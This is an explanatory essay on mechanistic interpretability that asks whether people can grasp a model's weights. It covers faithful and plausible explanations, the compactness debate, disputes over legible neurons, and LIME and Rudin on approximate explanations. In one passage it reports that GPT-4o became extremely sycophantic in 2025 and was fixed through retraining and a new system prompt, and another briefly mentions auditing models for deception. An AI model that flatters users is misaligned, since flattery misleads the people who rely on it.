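# Whether people can use a model's learned weights: approximate and faithful explanations

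## What weights are and what understanding them could mean

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, usually through a very large number of small corrections that reduce the model's error on example data, and afterwards they stay fixed. A simple regression model may have five weights, and the largest language models have trillions. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model, but the file does not describe what the weights do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that developers decide "how models learn, but not what they learn". Interpretability research tries to supply the missing description. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for it inside neural networks, in the steps between input and output.

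Any description short enough to be useful leaves out part of the model. Researchers in this field therefore keep asking how much an explanation can omit before it stops being an explanation of that model, and how anyone could check. Both questions are easier to pose about a network small enough to write on one line.

### A network small enough to read

This network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and one output, y:

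y = relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1)

The function relu (short for "rectified linear unit") leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so relu(2) = 2 and relu(−2) = 0. Each of the two relu terms is a hidden unit, a small calculation between the input and the output. The first hidden unit has a weight of 1 on x1 and a weight of −1 on x2. The second has the same weights with the signs reversed. The output adds the two units, each with a weight of 1, so the network has six weights in total. Most networks also have biases, constants that each unit adds to its sum; this one has three, all equal to zero.

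A forward pass runs an input through the network from start to finish. If x1 = 3 and x2 = 5, the first unit computes 3 − 5 = −2, which relu turns into 0. The second computes 5 − 3 = 2, which relu leaves unchanged. The output is 0 + 2 = 2, the distance between 3 and 5. If the inputs are swapped, the first unit gives 2 and the second gives 0, so the output is still 2.

The intermediate values 0 and 2 are activations, which change with every input, while the weights stay fixed. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares weights to the instructions of a compiled computer program and activations to the contents of its memory while it runs. Olah concludes from this that a weight is meaningful only to someone who understands the activations it connects. For example, a reader can interpret the number −1 only after learning that it is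 the weight from x2 to the unit that measures how far x1 exceeds x2.

Training can produce this kind of design without anyone specifying it. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, trained a network with three inputs and six hidden units to output the absolute value of each input. The network learned to use one unit for the positive side of each input and another for the negative side, which is the construction above applied to x instead of x1 − x2. This clean division depended on having enough hidden units. When the researchers gave networks 100 inputs but only 40 hidden units, and made most inputs zero most of the time, individual units handled several inputs at once. The researchers call this superposition, and it is a major reason real networks are hard to interpret.

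### Different weights, same function

The six weights above are one of infinitely many sets that compute the same distance. Double the incoming weights of the second unit, to −2 and 2, and halve its outgoing weight, to ½. On the inputs 3 and 5 the unit now has an activation of 4 where it had 2, and the output is still ½ × 4 = 2. In general, a network with one hidden layer computes

y = Σ aⱼ relu(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) + c

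where wⱼ holds the incoming weights of unit j, bⱼ is its bias, aⱼ is its outgoing weight and c is the output bias. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out the two ways to alter such a layer without altering its function. One is to multiply wⱼ and bⱼ by any positive number α and divide aⱼ by α, which works because relu(αz) = α relu(z). The other is to list the units in a different order, since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. A layer of h units has h! orderings: 2 for the distance network, 3,628,800 for a layer of ten. Reordering works with any activation function. Rescaling fails for some others, such as the sigmoid.

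In *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) proved that the list is complete for maps of the whole weight space that are regular enough (technically, "quasianalytic"). Among these maps, only rescalings, reorderings and combinations of the two preserve the function of a relu network. They also measured how much the raw count of weights overstates what a network can express. They used the covering number, which is the smallest number of functions needed so that every function the architecture can produce with bounded weights is within a distance ε of one of them. A naive count grows like ε^(−S), where S is the number of parameters, but the true growth is ε^(−(S−H)), where H is the number of units that can be rescaled. The distance network has S = 9 with its biases and H = 2, so halving ε multiplies the covering number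 by roughly 2⁷ = 128 rather than 2⁹ = 512.

The theorem concerns changes that preserve the network's function at every setting of the weights. Particular settings can allow more changes. For instance, if a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) shows that many architectures have a sizeable region of settings that allow no extra changes, but its results suggest that such settings become rarer as depth increases.

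The size of a single weight is therefore partly arbitrary. Rescaling a hidden unit leaves some quantities unchanged, such as the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight (1 × 1 and 2 × ½ are equal) and the ratio between two incoming weights. As a convention, the researchers who trained the absolute-value network rescaled every hidden unit so that its largest incoming weight had size 1 before they drew the network.

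### Four meanings of understanding

Someone who claims to understand a model may be able to predict its outputs, say what each part does, state the algorithm the parts carry out together, or change the model and get the effect they intended. People have some of these abilities without the others more often than one might expect. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gave the first two their standard names.

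Lipton calls the first simulatability. In the strict version, a person takes the input and the weights and works through every calculation in a reasonable time. Anyone can do this for the distance network. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human limits leave little room for dispute. He concludes that no type of model is interpretable by nature, since a linear model with enough inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Later researchers use the word more loosely, for how well a person predicts a model's outputs when given an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), following earlier work by Hase and Bansal, distinguishes two tests. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output, and predicts the new output when the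 input is altered. Someone who has heard only that "the network computes distance" would pass both tests without having seen a weight, so predicting outputs correctly is weak evidence of knowing how the network works inside.

Lipton calls knowing the parts decomposability, meaning that every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It requires meaningful inputs, and it can fail even with them. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) rewrote a language model of 2.9 million parameters as direct connections between readable parts. The largest direct connection from the text fragment "IN" to a possible next fragment pointed to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that connection affected the output, it made the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues attribute such connections to the model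 squeezing more connections through its narrow internal layer than the layer can keep apart. Other large connections in the same model were useful, so there is no simple rule for telling from the raw weights which connections help.

Lipton's third term, algorithmic transparency, refers to the training procedure, for example whether training always converges to the same solution. A three-level scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr is better suited to describing the algorithm a network has learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply it to neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In the distance network, the computational level is the goal, which is to find the distance between two numbers. The algorithmic level is the method, which is to take two one-sided differences and add them. The implementation level is the multiplications and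 additions with six particular weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that people already know the implementation level of every neural network, to any precision they like, and that this has not given them the other two levels.

Understanding a model's weights could also mean being able to control its behavior. For example, someone who knows what each part of the distance network does can make it respond only when x1 is the larger number by setting the second unit's outgoing weight to zero. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether knowing where a language model stores a fact similarly shows where to edit it. Earlier researchers had used causal tracing to find the layers that store a fact, and had then edited those layers. The study found that the tracing results gave no insight into which layer was best to edit when replacing a stored fact with a new one, and that edits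 elsewhere also worked. In one variant of the task, the tracing results were somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer alone predicted it far better. This is evidence against using causal tracing to guide edits, but weaker evidence against understanding in general, because knowing where a fact is stored is much less than knowing what the parts there do.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

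Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse two properties of explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. A text generator trained on human-written justifications will produce plausible ones for any decision, whether or not they reflect how the model made it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination of the two properties when a judge is shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

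Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would perform better, even though every highlight is a false claim about the model. They think models designed to be readable need testing too. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) treat this issue as central to the dispute between researchers who build models to be explainable and researchers who explain finished models, and find that both groups have taken faithfulness for granted.

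Jacovi and Goldberg also propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and task, and on which region of inputs, rather than classifying it as faithful or unfaithful. An explanation approximates the model and loses information, so a determined critic will always find an input on which the two differ. The distance network shows why the region matters. The explanation "y = x1 − x2" is exactly right whenever x1 is at least as large as x2, and wrong everywhere else. If the larger number comes first in 95% of the test cases, the explanation scores 95%.

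That score measures output agreement, how often an explanation gives the same outputs as the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish it from internal faithfulness, which they call explanatory faithfulness. This is the degree to which the explanation's intermediate values match the model's activations, layer by layer, over a stated set of inputs. For example, the explanation "find the larger number, find the smaller number, subtract" gives the same outputs as the distance network on every input. But on 3 and 5 its intermediate values are 5 and 3, while the network's are 0 and 2. No unit in the network finds the larger number, so someone who relied on this explanation to plan an edit would search for a part that does not exist.

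Because of the symmetries described earlier, a comparison of intermediate values has to allow for rescaled and reordered units. The version of the network with doubled weights, for example, has an activation of 4 where the original has 2, yet it works in the same way. The comparison also needs a threshold. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) require that a reader could rebuild each part of the model from its explanation to within a tolerance ε, using a measure of distance that suits the reader's purpose. They prefer the shortest explanation that meets this threshold. A tolerance for each part does not by itself limit the error of the whole, because later parts can magnify the errors of earlier ones.

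### A drop-in replacement

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an online post by Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), contains one of the clearer statements of what a faithful account of a whole network would be. Hubinger summarised Olah's hope that researchers could turn a neural network into readable code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, that is faithful to the network. Olah replied that the summary was pretty accurate. A commenter, Wei Dai, asked whether "faithful" meant identical to the network in its inputs and outputs or only right about the important elements.

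Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah at OpenAI, placed faithfulness on a spectrum. Goh had discussed the answer with Olah but did not claim to speak for him. Goh wrote that exact identity is nearly impossible because of how computers round numbers. Goh's working definition was an interpretable network that could be a drop-in replacement for the original "with no impact on final accuracy". Researchers may round weights up or down and delete weights that don't affect accuracy. Goh added that the team was not interested in making interpretable approximations of the original.

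The distinction between permitted rounding and forbidden approximation is less sharp than it sounds. Suppose training had left the second unit of the distance network with weights of −1.003 and 0.998. On 3 and 5 it would give 1.981. Rounding the weights to −1 and 1 changes that to 2, which makes no difference if the task only needs the nearest whole number. The rounded network is still strictly an approximation, but on the most natural reading, Goh ruled out only simpler stand-ins that perform worse than the original.

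Goh's definition sets a strict standard for performance, but meeting it does not guarantee that a replacement gives the same outputs as the original model or computes them the same way. Two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 20% of inputs. A replacement could also reach full accuracy by a different method. Goh's examples avoid this because they alter the original weights only slightly, which tends to preserve the internal steps. A readable program written from scratch would need a separate check that its steps match the model's.

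### What each kind of evidence can answer

Argument can clarify what an explanation would have to achieve, but it cannot show that anyone has achieved it. Mathematics can establish when a weight has a definite interpretation. Experiments with people measure whether seeing a model's internals helps readers predict its behavior or catch more of its mistakes. A case study can demonstrate that a complete interpretation is possible for at least one network, usually a small one. To test whether part of a network does what an explanation claims, researchers remove an activation (ablation) or replace it with one from a different input (patching). For large models, they can measure how much a readable substitute differs from the original in its outputs or internal steps. Control tests use random networks, or networks whose workings researchers already know, to check whether a method would produce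 an equally convincing explanation when there is nothing to find. A proof can limit the error on every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody has tested. Practical use in AI laboratories shows whether an explanation helped anyone find or fix a problem.

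## Arguments about whether millions of weights can be made graspable

At one weight a second, reading a trillion weights would take about 31,700 years, so nobody will ever read a large language model from start to finish. Reading a million weights would take only 11.6 days, but a person who did it would still not know what the model does, because the weights act in combination.

Suppose a network has ten inputs, one output and a single layer of 100 relu units. Counting biases, it has 1,201 adjustable numbers, which take 20 minutes to read. On any input, each unit is either on or off, depending on whether its sum is positive, and for a fixed pattern of on and off the output is an ordinary linear formula in the ten inputs. The distance network from the previous section has two such formulas, x1 − x2 and x2 − x1. A layer of n units with d inputs can have as many as

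C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of n. With 100 units and ten inputs that comes to about 19 trillion formulas, and listing them at one a second would take more than 600,000 years.

The network may still be understandable. The word "distance" summarizes both formulas of the distance network, and a network with trillions of formulas may have an equally short summary. Researchers disagree about whether networks trained on complicated tasks have such a summary, and about whether a person needs one.

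### The argument from compactness

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt that trained neural networks can be summarised briefly. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, an engineer can read every weight, compute any activation and run any experiment on the network, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Yet Lillicrap and Kording report that neither they nor anyone they know feels able to explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog. They conclude that a person can have a complete description of a network without understanding it.

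Lillicrap and Kording think trained networks are hard to understand because no one has a compact description of them. Engineers understand the training code because it fits on a few pages, and they can vary it and apply it to new problems. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that with a similarly compact description of a trained network, someone could write a network that recognises images or plays Go without training it. They say people have not so far reached this kind of understanding without compactness, but leave open whether other intelligent beings could.

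Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules, in order of importance, cannot lose. No comparably short set of rules is known for Go. Lillicrap and Kording put the number of reasonably probable Go games at about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ (800 moves with 100 options each). They note that a rule that halves the possibilities is almost useless; narrowing 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games down to one would take more than 5,300 halvings. They describe the rules of good play as heavy-tailed, meaning that after any small number of rules, the remaining ones still carry a lot of information about how to improve.

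A huge number of possible games does not imply that playing well takes a long list of rules. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from heaps, and the number of possible games grows without limit as the heaps get larger. Yet one rule in binary arithmetic wins from every winnable position. For Go, the better evidence is that people have long tried to put good play into instruction books, largely without success. This is evidence that a short description is hard to find, and weaker evidence that none exists.

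Lillicrap and Kording next argue from everyday knowledge, much of which follows from no principle. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. They cite an estimate that people know roughly 30,000 categories of object, and suggest that people may know megabytes about each. A model that performs like a person has to store such facts, and a summary that omits them cannot perform as well. Lillicrap and Kording also note that, as of 2019, researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters. A person could read that many numbers in 28 hours, but Lillicrap and Kording say that even the shrunken networks are not understandable in any meaningful way.

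They therefore recommend studying what can be described briefly: the architecture, the learning rule and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). They were writing mainly for neuroscientists, and urge them to ask of the brain "how it learns to work". This advice leaves out much of what someone would want to know about a particular finished model. The same architecture, learning rule and loss function produce different models from different data, so studying these alone does not show what any one model has learned.

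Physicists can predict the behavior of a gas from a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, even though it contains an enormous number of atoms. Some neuroscientists hope for a similar middle level of description for the brain. Lillicrap and Kording reject the analogy because the atoms in a gas are identical, interchangeable and quick to lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. The same objection applies to trained networks. For example, the four incoming weights in the distance network average zero, but they would also average zero if all four were zero, and then the output would be 0 on every input. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a rough middle-level account could help to predict something simple, such as eye movements.

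They say people may one day understand a network trained on ImageNet, and that researchers might instead look for a proof that nobody can. They do not claim to have shown that such understanding is impossible.

### Accounts too long for one reader

Olah hopes for an account of a model in readable code as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. People could read such an account piece by piece, even though it would not be compact. The kernel has tens of millions of lines, and reading 30 million at one line a second would take nearly a year, but programmers don't need to read them all. Someone who wants to know how the kernel handles one type of disk can read that part and rely on short descriptions of the other parts.

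This is a good answer to the balloon example. An encyclopedia is also hard to compress, but people use it easily because they can look up balloons and ignore the rest. The answer is weaker for whatever a network does with its facts. Programmers can read the kernel in pieces because other programmers wrote it in pieces, named them and limited how they interact. Training does not require a network to be organized this way, so Olah's hope depends on networks having separable parts anyway.

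Others expect the explanation to be even longer. In an online discussion among people interested in interpretability, one commenter suggested that a 10-terabyte model might need a "model manual" of around 10 terabytes. A person reading five words a second would need roughly 10,000 years to read it. Another participant found the estimate reasonable and expected AI systems to do most of the work. That would solve the time problem, but people would then need a way to check that the AI systems' summaries were faithful.

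The second participant also argued that how much of the network must be explained depends on the purpose. In the participant's illustrative figures, an audit for deception might require explaining only 0.0001% of the network, while a method that has to keep working as training continues might require more than 99.99%. In a model with a trillion weights, 0.0001% is a million weights, which would take the 11.6 days of reading described at the start of this section. But the auditor would first have to find the right million, and would also have to justify the claim that the other 99.9999% contains no other route to deception.

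In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025), a researcher at Stanford University, responds to the worry that as systems become more complex, faithful explanations of them become too complex to use. Potts argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. This is a fair argument for trying, but it does not address whether a faithful explanation can be compact enough to use. Lillicrap and Kording had already granted that researchers have full access to the network and concluded that access was not enough. Potts concedes that current approaches to explanation may fail but is optimistic that researchers can find others.

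Potts has a stronger reply to the complaint, also made by Lillicrap and Kording in 2019, that interpretability never improves models. He lists cases in which studying a network's internals led to a better design. Zeiler and Fergus used a method for tracing a classifier's decisions to build a record-setting image classifier in 2013, and later researchers improved vision models after discovering that some of the models' tokens were serving as registers. None of these improvements required a complete account of a network. On safety, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. Potts says that, as far as the public knows, no analysis of circuits played a part.

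People may also be able to learn from a network without a written account of it. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an experiment by Been Kim of Google DeepMind, in which chess grandmasters learned concepts from the chess program AlphaZero by solving chess puzzles. They got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they explicitly understood some of the ideas behind the program's moves, though it is hard to judge how completely. If this holds up, experts can absorb part of what a network knows even in a game with no short list of winning rules. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand, a prospect he calls the "dystopia of future science".

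### What an explanation has to compress

The arguments above compare an explanation's length with the length of the list of weights. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, thought it premature to worry about length. He compared himself to a 17th-century scholar looking at a Toyota Corolla, who needs to learn how a combustion engine works and has no use for a description of every plate and cable. Bushnaq wanted a sketch of a program that could talk and that he could write himself, without any training by a computer. This is close to the test that Lillicrap and Kording had proposed for image recognition and Go.

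Ryan Greenblatt replied that such a program might not exist. He guessed that something close to it exists but would be disappointing and mostly unilluminating, and that something tremendously complex might be illuminating to anyone who fully understood it. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, considered the TinyStories models, which are small language models that write simple children's stories. He guessed that a program extracted from one of them would be tens or hundreds of megabytes of tangled code. One version mentioned in the thread has 21 million weights, which fill 84 megabytes at four bytes each, so by his estimate the extracted program could be as long as the model itself.

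Jason Gross thought the participants should measure and compress the trace of the computation, meaning every step the network takes on every training example, rather than the list of weights. The weights are like a program's source code, and shortening source code does not necessarily make the program easier to follow. Gross drew this lesson from writing formal proofs about what models do, which a later section covers.

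The distance network has only six weights. Running it on every pair of whole numbers from 1 to 100 takes 10,000 runs of five steps each (two subtractions, two uses of relu and one addition), or 50,000 steps in total. Someone could confirm that the network computes distance on these inputs by checking every step, but a person who understands the network needs only two cases. If x1 is at least as large as x2, the first unit gives the distance and the second gives 0; otherwise, the reverse is true. This explanation is longer than the list of weights but far shorter than a trace of all 50,000 steps.

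In large models the gap is much wider. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an ordinary model performs about two arithmetic steps per weight for each token. A model with a billion weights that processes a trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10²¹ steps, two trillion times as many as it has weights. By Gross's standard, even a manual as long as the model could greatly compress this computation and so might count as a real explanation, but no person would have time to read it. Gross accepted that the reader still has to hold the whole explanation in their head at once.

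### The dispute over legible neurons

To understand a network in pieces, a reader needs to know what the pieces are. The obvious candidates are the hidden units, or neurons, but many researchers had given up on reading them directly because a single neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, famously responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually attribute this to superposition, which they expect when a network has too few neurons to give each feature its own.

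In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. He had helped establish the older view while at OpenAI, as a co-author of *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). That article introduced superposition using the example of a circuit in which information about cars appeared to spread into neurons for dogs.

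Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. The journalist 高 (2026) explains in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* how Cammarata's team reached this conclusion. Researchers used to study a neuron by generating the image that activated it most strongly. Because the training photographs included so many cats and dogs, these images tended to pick up whiskers and fur whatever the neuron detected. Cammarata's team forced the generated images to activate the network along the same path as real photographs, and also looked for images that lowered the neuron's activation. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat activated it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it. The team also concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera, which applies to cars as well as dogs.

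Reinterpreting two examples does not establish much about neurons in general, since a sufficiently broad label can fit almost any mixture. Cammarata's retrained networks are better evidence. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. After he changed the architecture, but not the model's size or training data, he judged 99–100% of them easy to interpret. He calls the result "the first non-trivial neural network I feel I mostly understand". He also tested whether a shortage of neurons causes individual neurons to mix unrelated features. 高 reports that Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network again. The ten neurons were still interpretable, but each responded to a wider range of features. One neuron for curves and rings, for example, replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

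This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, where superposition did appear in networks with 100 inputs and only 40 hidden units. One possible reason is that those inputs were designed to be unrelated numbers, so the network had no broader categories to fall back on, whereas photographs contain many.

For language models, Cammarata's evidence is more preliminary. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, have one main job. (Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand roughly 2–4%. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, though in a different model and with weaker tools. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the Qwen percentages depend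 on how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it, and on what counts as one job.

The essay drew a lot of praise, including from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Landymore's *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (2026). Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026) describes three researchers who were less enthusiastic. Potts said that the essay amounted to little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. He had defended interpretability a year earlier, so his criticism is hard to dismiss as hostility to the field. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, put current understanding of the leading models' internals below 0.01% and thought the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update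 to the big picture. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Nanda and other colleagues, reported that their team had already moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could address directly.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% may be compatible, because a person can know what every neuron responds to and still not know what the network computes. In the distance network, one unit responds when x1 is larger and the other when x2 is larger, so both have clear labels. If the output subtracted the second unit instead of adding it, the labels would stay the same, but the network would compute x1 − x2 instead of the distance. Cammarata says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Hilton's figure is hard to assess because researchers have no agreed unit for measuring how much of a model they understand.

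*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion that Goodfire published in November, describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. Outsiders have examined the sparsity claim most closely. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) explains that Tigges and colleagues used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks called experts. When they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. They made this measurement on one model and left untouched an additional expert that processes every token.

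inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which on its own would suggest that bigger models are cleaner. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also grew with size in the three other families of ordinary (dense) models, by between 1.4 and 6.1 times, over narrower ranges of size. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect one-line label, reading the labels relevant to a single token would take more than three days at one a second. These counts are not minimums, because they depend on how the researchers choose which neurons to keep. In the model that Goodfire tested, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active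 neurons once the additional expert is counted, but 12% is enough if the researchers rank all the active neurons together, including that expert's.

Even if people could understand every neuron, they would also have to explain the connections between neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata that superposition is unlikely in the neurons, because she thinks it would cause too much interference there. But she expects something like it in the residual stream, the shared channel through which a language model's layers pass information to each other. If she is right, a reader could understand the neurons at both ends of a connection and still struggle to tell whether the connection does anything useful, as Turner and colleagues found with the link from "IN" to "utions".

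testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a separate problem, which is that the difficulty of interpreting a model depends on the prompts that researchers study. Part of the original motive for this research was to anticipate harmful behavior in unfamiliar situations. A neuron's label may be accurate on ordinary text and wrong on the unusual inputs that matter most for that purpose.

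## Arguments about when an approximate explanation is enough

If a complete account of a large model would be too long for anyone to read, people will have to rely on accounts that are incomplete or partly wrong. Scientists already use such accounts. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas to its amount n, using a constant R. It treats the gas as points that never affect one another, which is not true of any real gas. Yet it correctly predicts that the pressure in a sealed bottle of air rises by about 14% when the air warms from 20 °C to 60 °C. Philosophers call such a deliberate falsehood an idealisation, and some of them think that approximate explanations of machine-learning models can be useful for the same reason.

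### Falsehoods that help

When physicists model the moment just before a drop breaks away from a dripping tap, they can treat the water as a vertical line and ignore gravity. Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, argues that such falsehoods save work and also reveal patterns that people can see only by ignoring the details. Someone who calculated the flow in full detail would still not see that gravity makes no difference at that moment, or that other liquids form drops in the same way.

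Elgin also points out that "approximation" can mean several things. A model can be slightly wrong everywhere, or right almost everywhere with a few large errors. It can be right only in the cases that scientists care about, or right about a group while wrong about every member. An explanation of a neural network can be approximate in any of these ways, and a single score for output agreement does not show which.

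Potochnik argues in *Idealization and Many Aims* that whether a falsehood is acceptable depends on its role in the model and on what the model is for. Biologists often assume that a population is infinite, which removes genetic drift, the effect of chance on which genes spread. This assumption helps biologists study natural selection, but those studying drift can't use it. The philosopher Michael Strevens is stricter and would let scientists distort only factors that make no difference to the result. Potochnik would also let them distort factors that do make a difference, if those are incidental to the question.

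### From gases to machine-learning models

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, applies this reasoning to LIME, a widely used method for explaining single decisions. LIME takes one case, such as a loan application, and makes many altered copies, for example with a different income or debt. It runs the original model on each copy and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real case. The linear model multiplies each feature, such as income, by a fixed number called its coefficient, then adds up the results. The features with the largest coefficients become the explanation.

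Critics object that LIME's formula computes something quite different from the original model and sometimes gives different answers, so it offers a rationalisation instead of real understanding. Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion, because the ideal gas law also misdescribes how gases work and sometimes gives wrong answers, yet it still helps us understand them. He argues that LIME has the benefits of a good idealisation: it is simple, it marks unimportant inputs by setting their influence to zero, and it focuses on the pattern the user cares about. He claims only that there is no objection in principle to using LIME this way, and concedes that LIME and similar methods often give conflicting explanations of the same decision and that many current uses may be poorly supported.

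The distance network from the first section shows how LIME can succeed or fail on the same model. Near the input (3, 5), x2 is always larger, so LIME would find y = x2 − x1, which is exactly right there. Around (4, 4), x1 is larger in half of the altered copies and x2 in the other half. These cancel out, so the best linear formula gives both inputs a coefficient of zero. A reader would conclude that neither input matters, although changing either one changes the output. LIME can report that its formula fits badly, but the reader has to check for this.

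Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares the gas law with an idealisation that failed. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model in which nitrogen pollution from roads spread only 5 km, while pollution from farms travelled much farther. The 5 km limit made the model easier to compute but overstated how much farms were to blame, and the modellers later removed it. Physicists can add terms to the gas law for the forces between particles and confirm that these terms are tiny at low pressure and high temperature.

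Explanations of machine-learning models need a similar check, and Sullivan considers several. One is whether the explanation gives the same output as the model on every input. In an earlier comparison of methods, the best one reached only about 85% agreement. Another is whether the model's decision stays the same after someone removes every input the explanation treats as irrelevant. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had run this test. She concludes that LIME and a related method, SHAP, often fail as idealisations. She also notes that physicists know roughly where the gas law stops working, while many people who receive an explanation of an automated decision know little about machine learning.

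### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a second, simpler model built to explain a black box "must be wrong". A black box here is a model that is secret or too complicated for people to follow. If the simpler model matched the black box on every input, people could use it instead. When they still need the black box, the simpler model must therefore differ from it somewhere. If the two models agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell which 10% has no reason to trust it in any particular case.

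Rudin thinks a more important problem is that an explanation can match a model's outputs while giving the wrong reasons for them. Most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Because all three are correlated in the data, a simple model based on race could predict those models' outputs fairly well. A defendant given the simple model as an explanation would be wrongly told that the prediction was due to race. Such an explanation might do well on agreement, but it would fail the removal test, because removing age and criminal history would change the original model's predictions. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it claimed that COMPAS, a secret tool that American courts use, depends on race.

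Rudin recommends using models that are readable from the start. COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, uses more than 130 factors, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain an error. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests equally well. She calls it a myth that accuracy always requires complexity. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%, while readable results helped her team find errors in the data and improve the predictions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same recommendation, arguing that one false alarm or missed case may be too many when the stakes are high.

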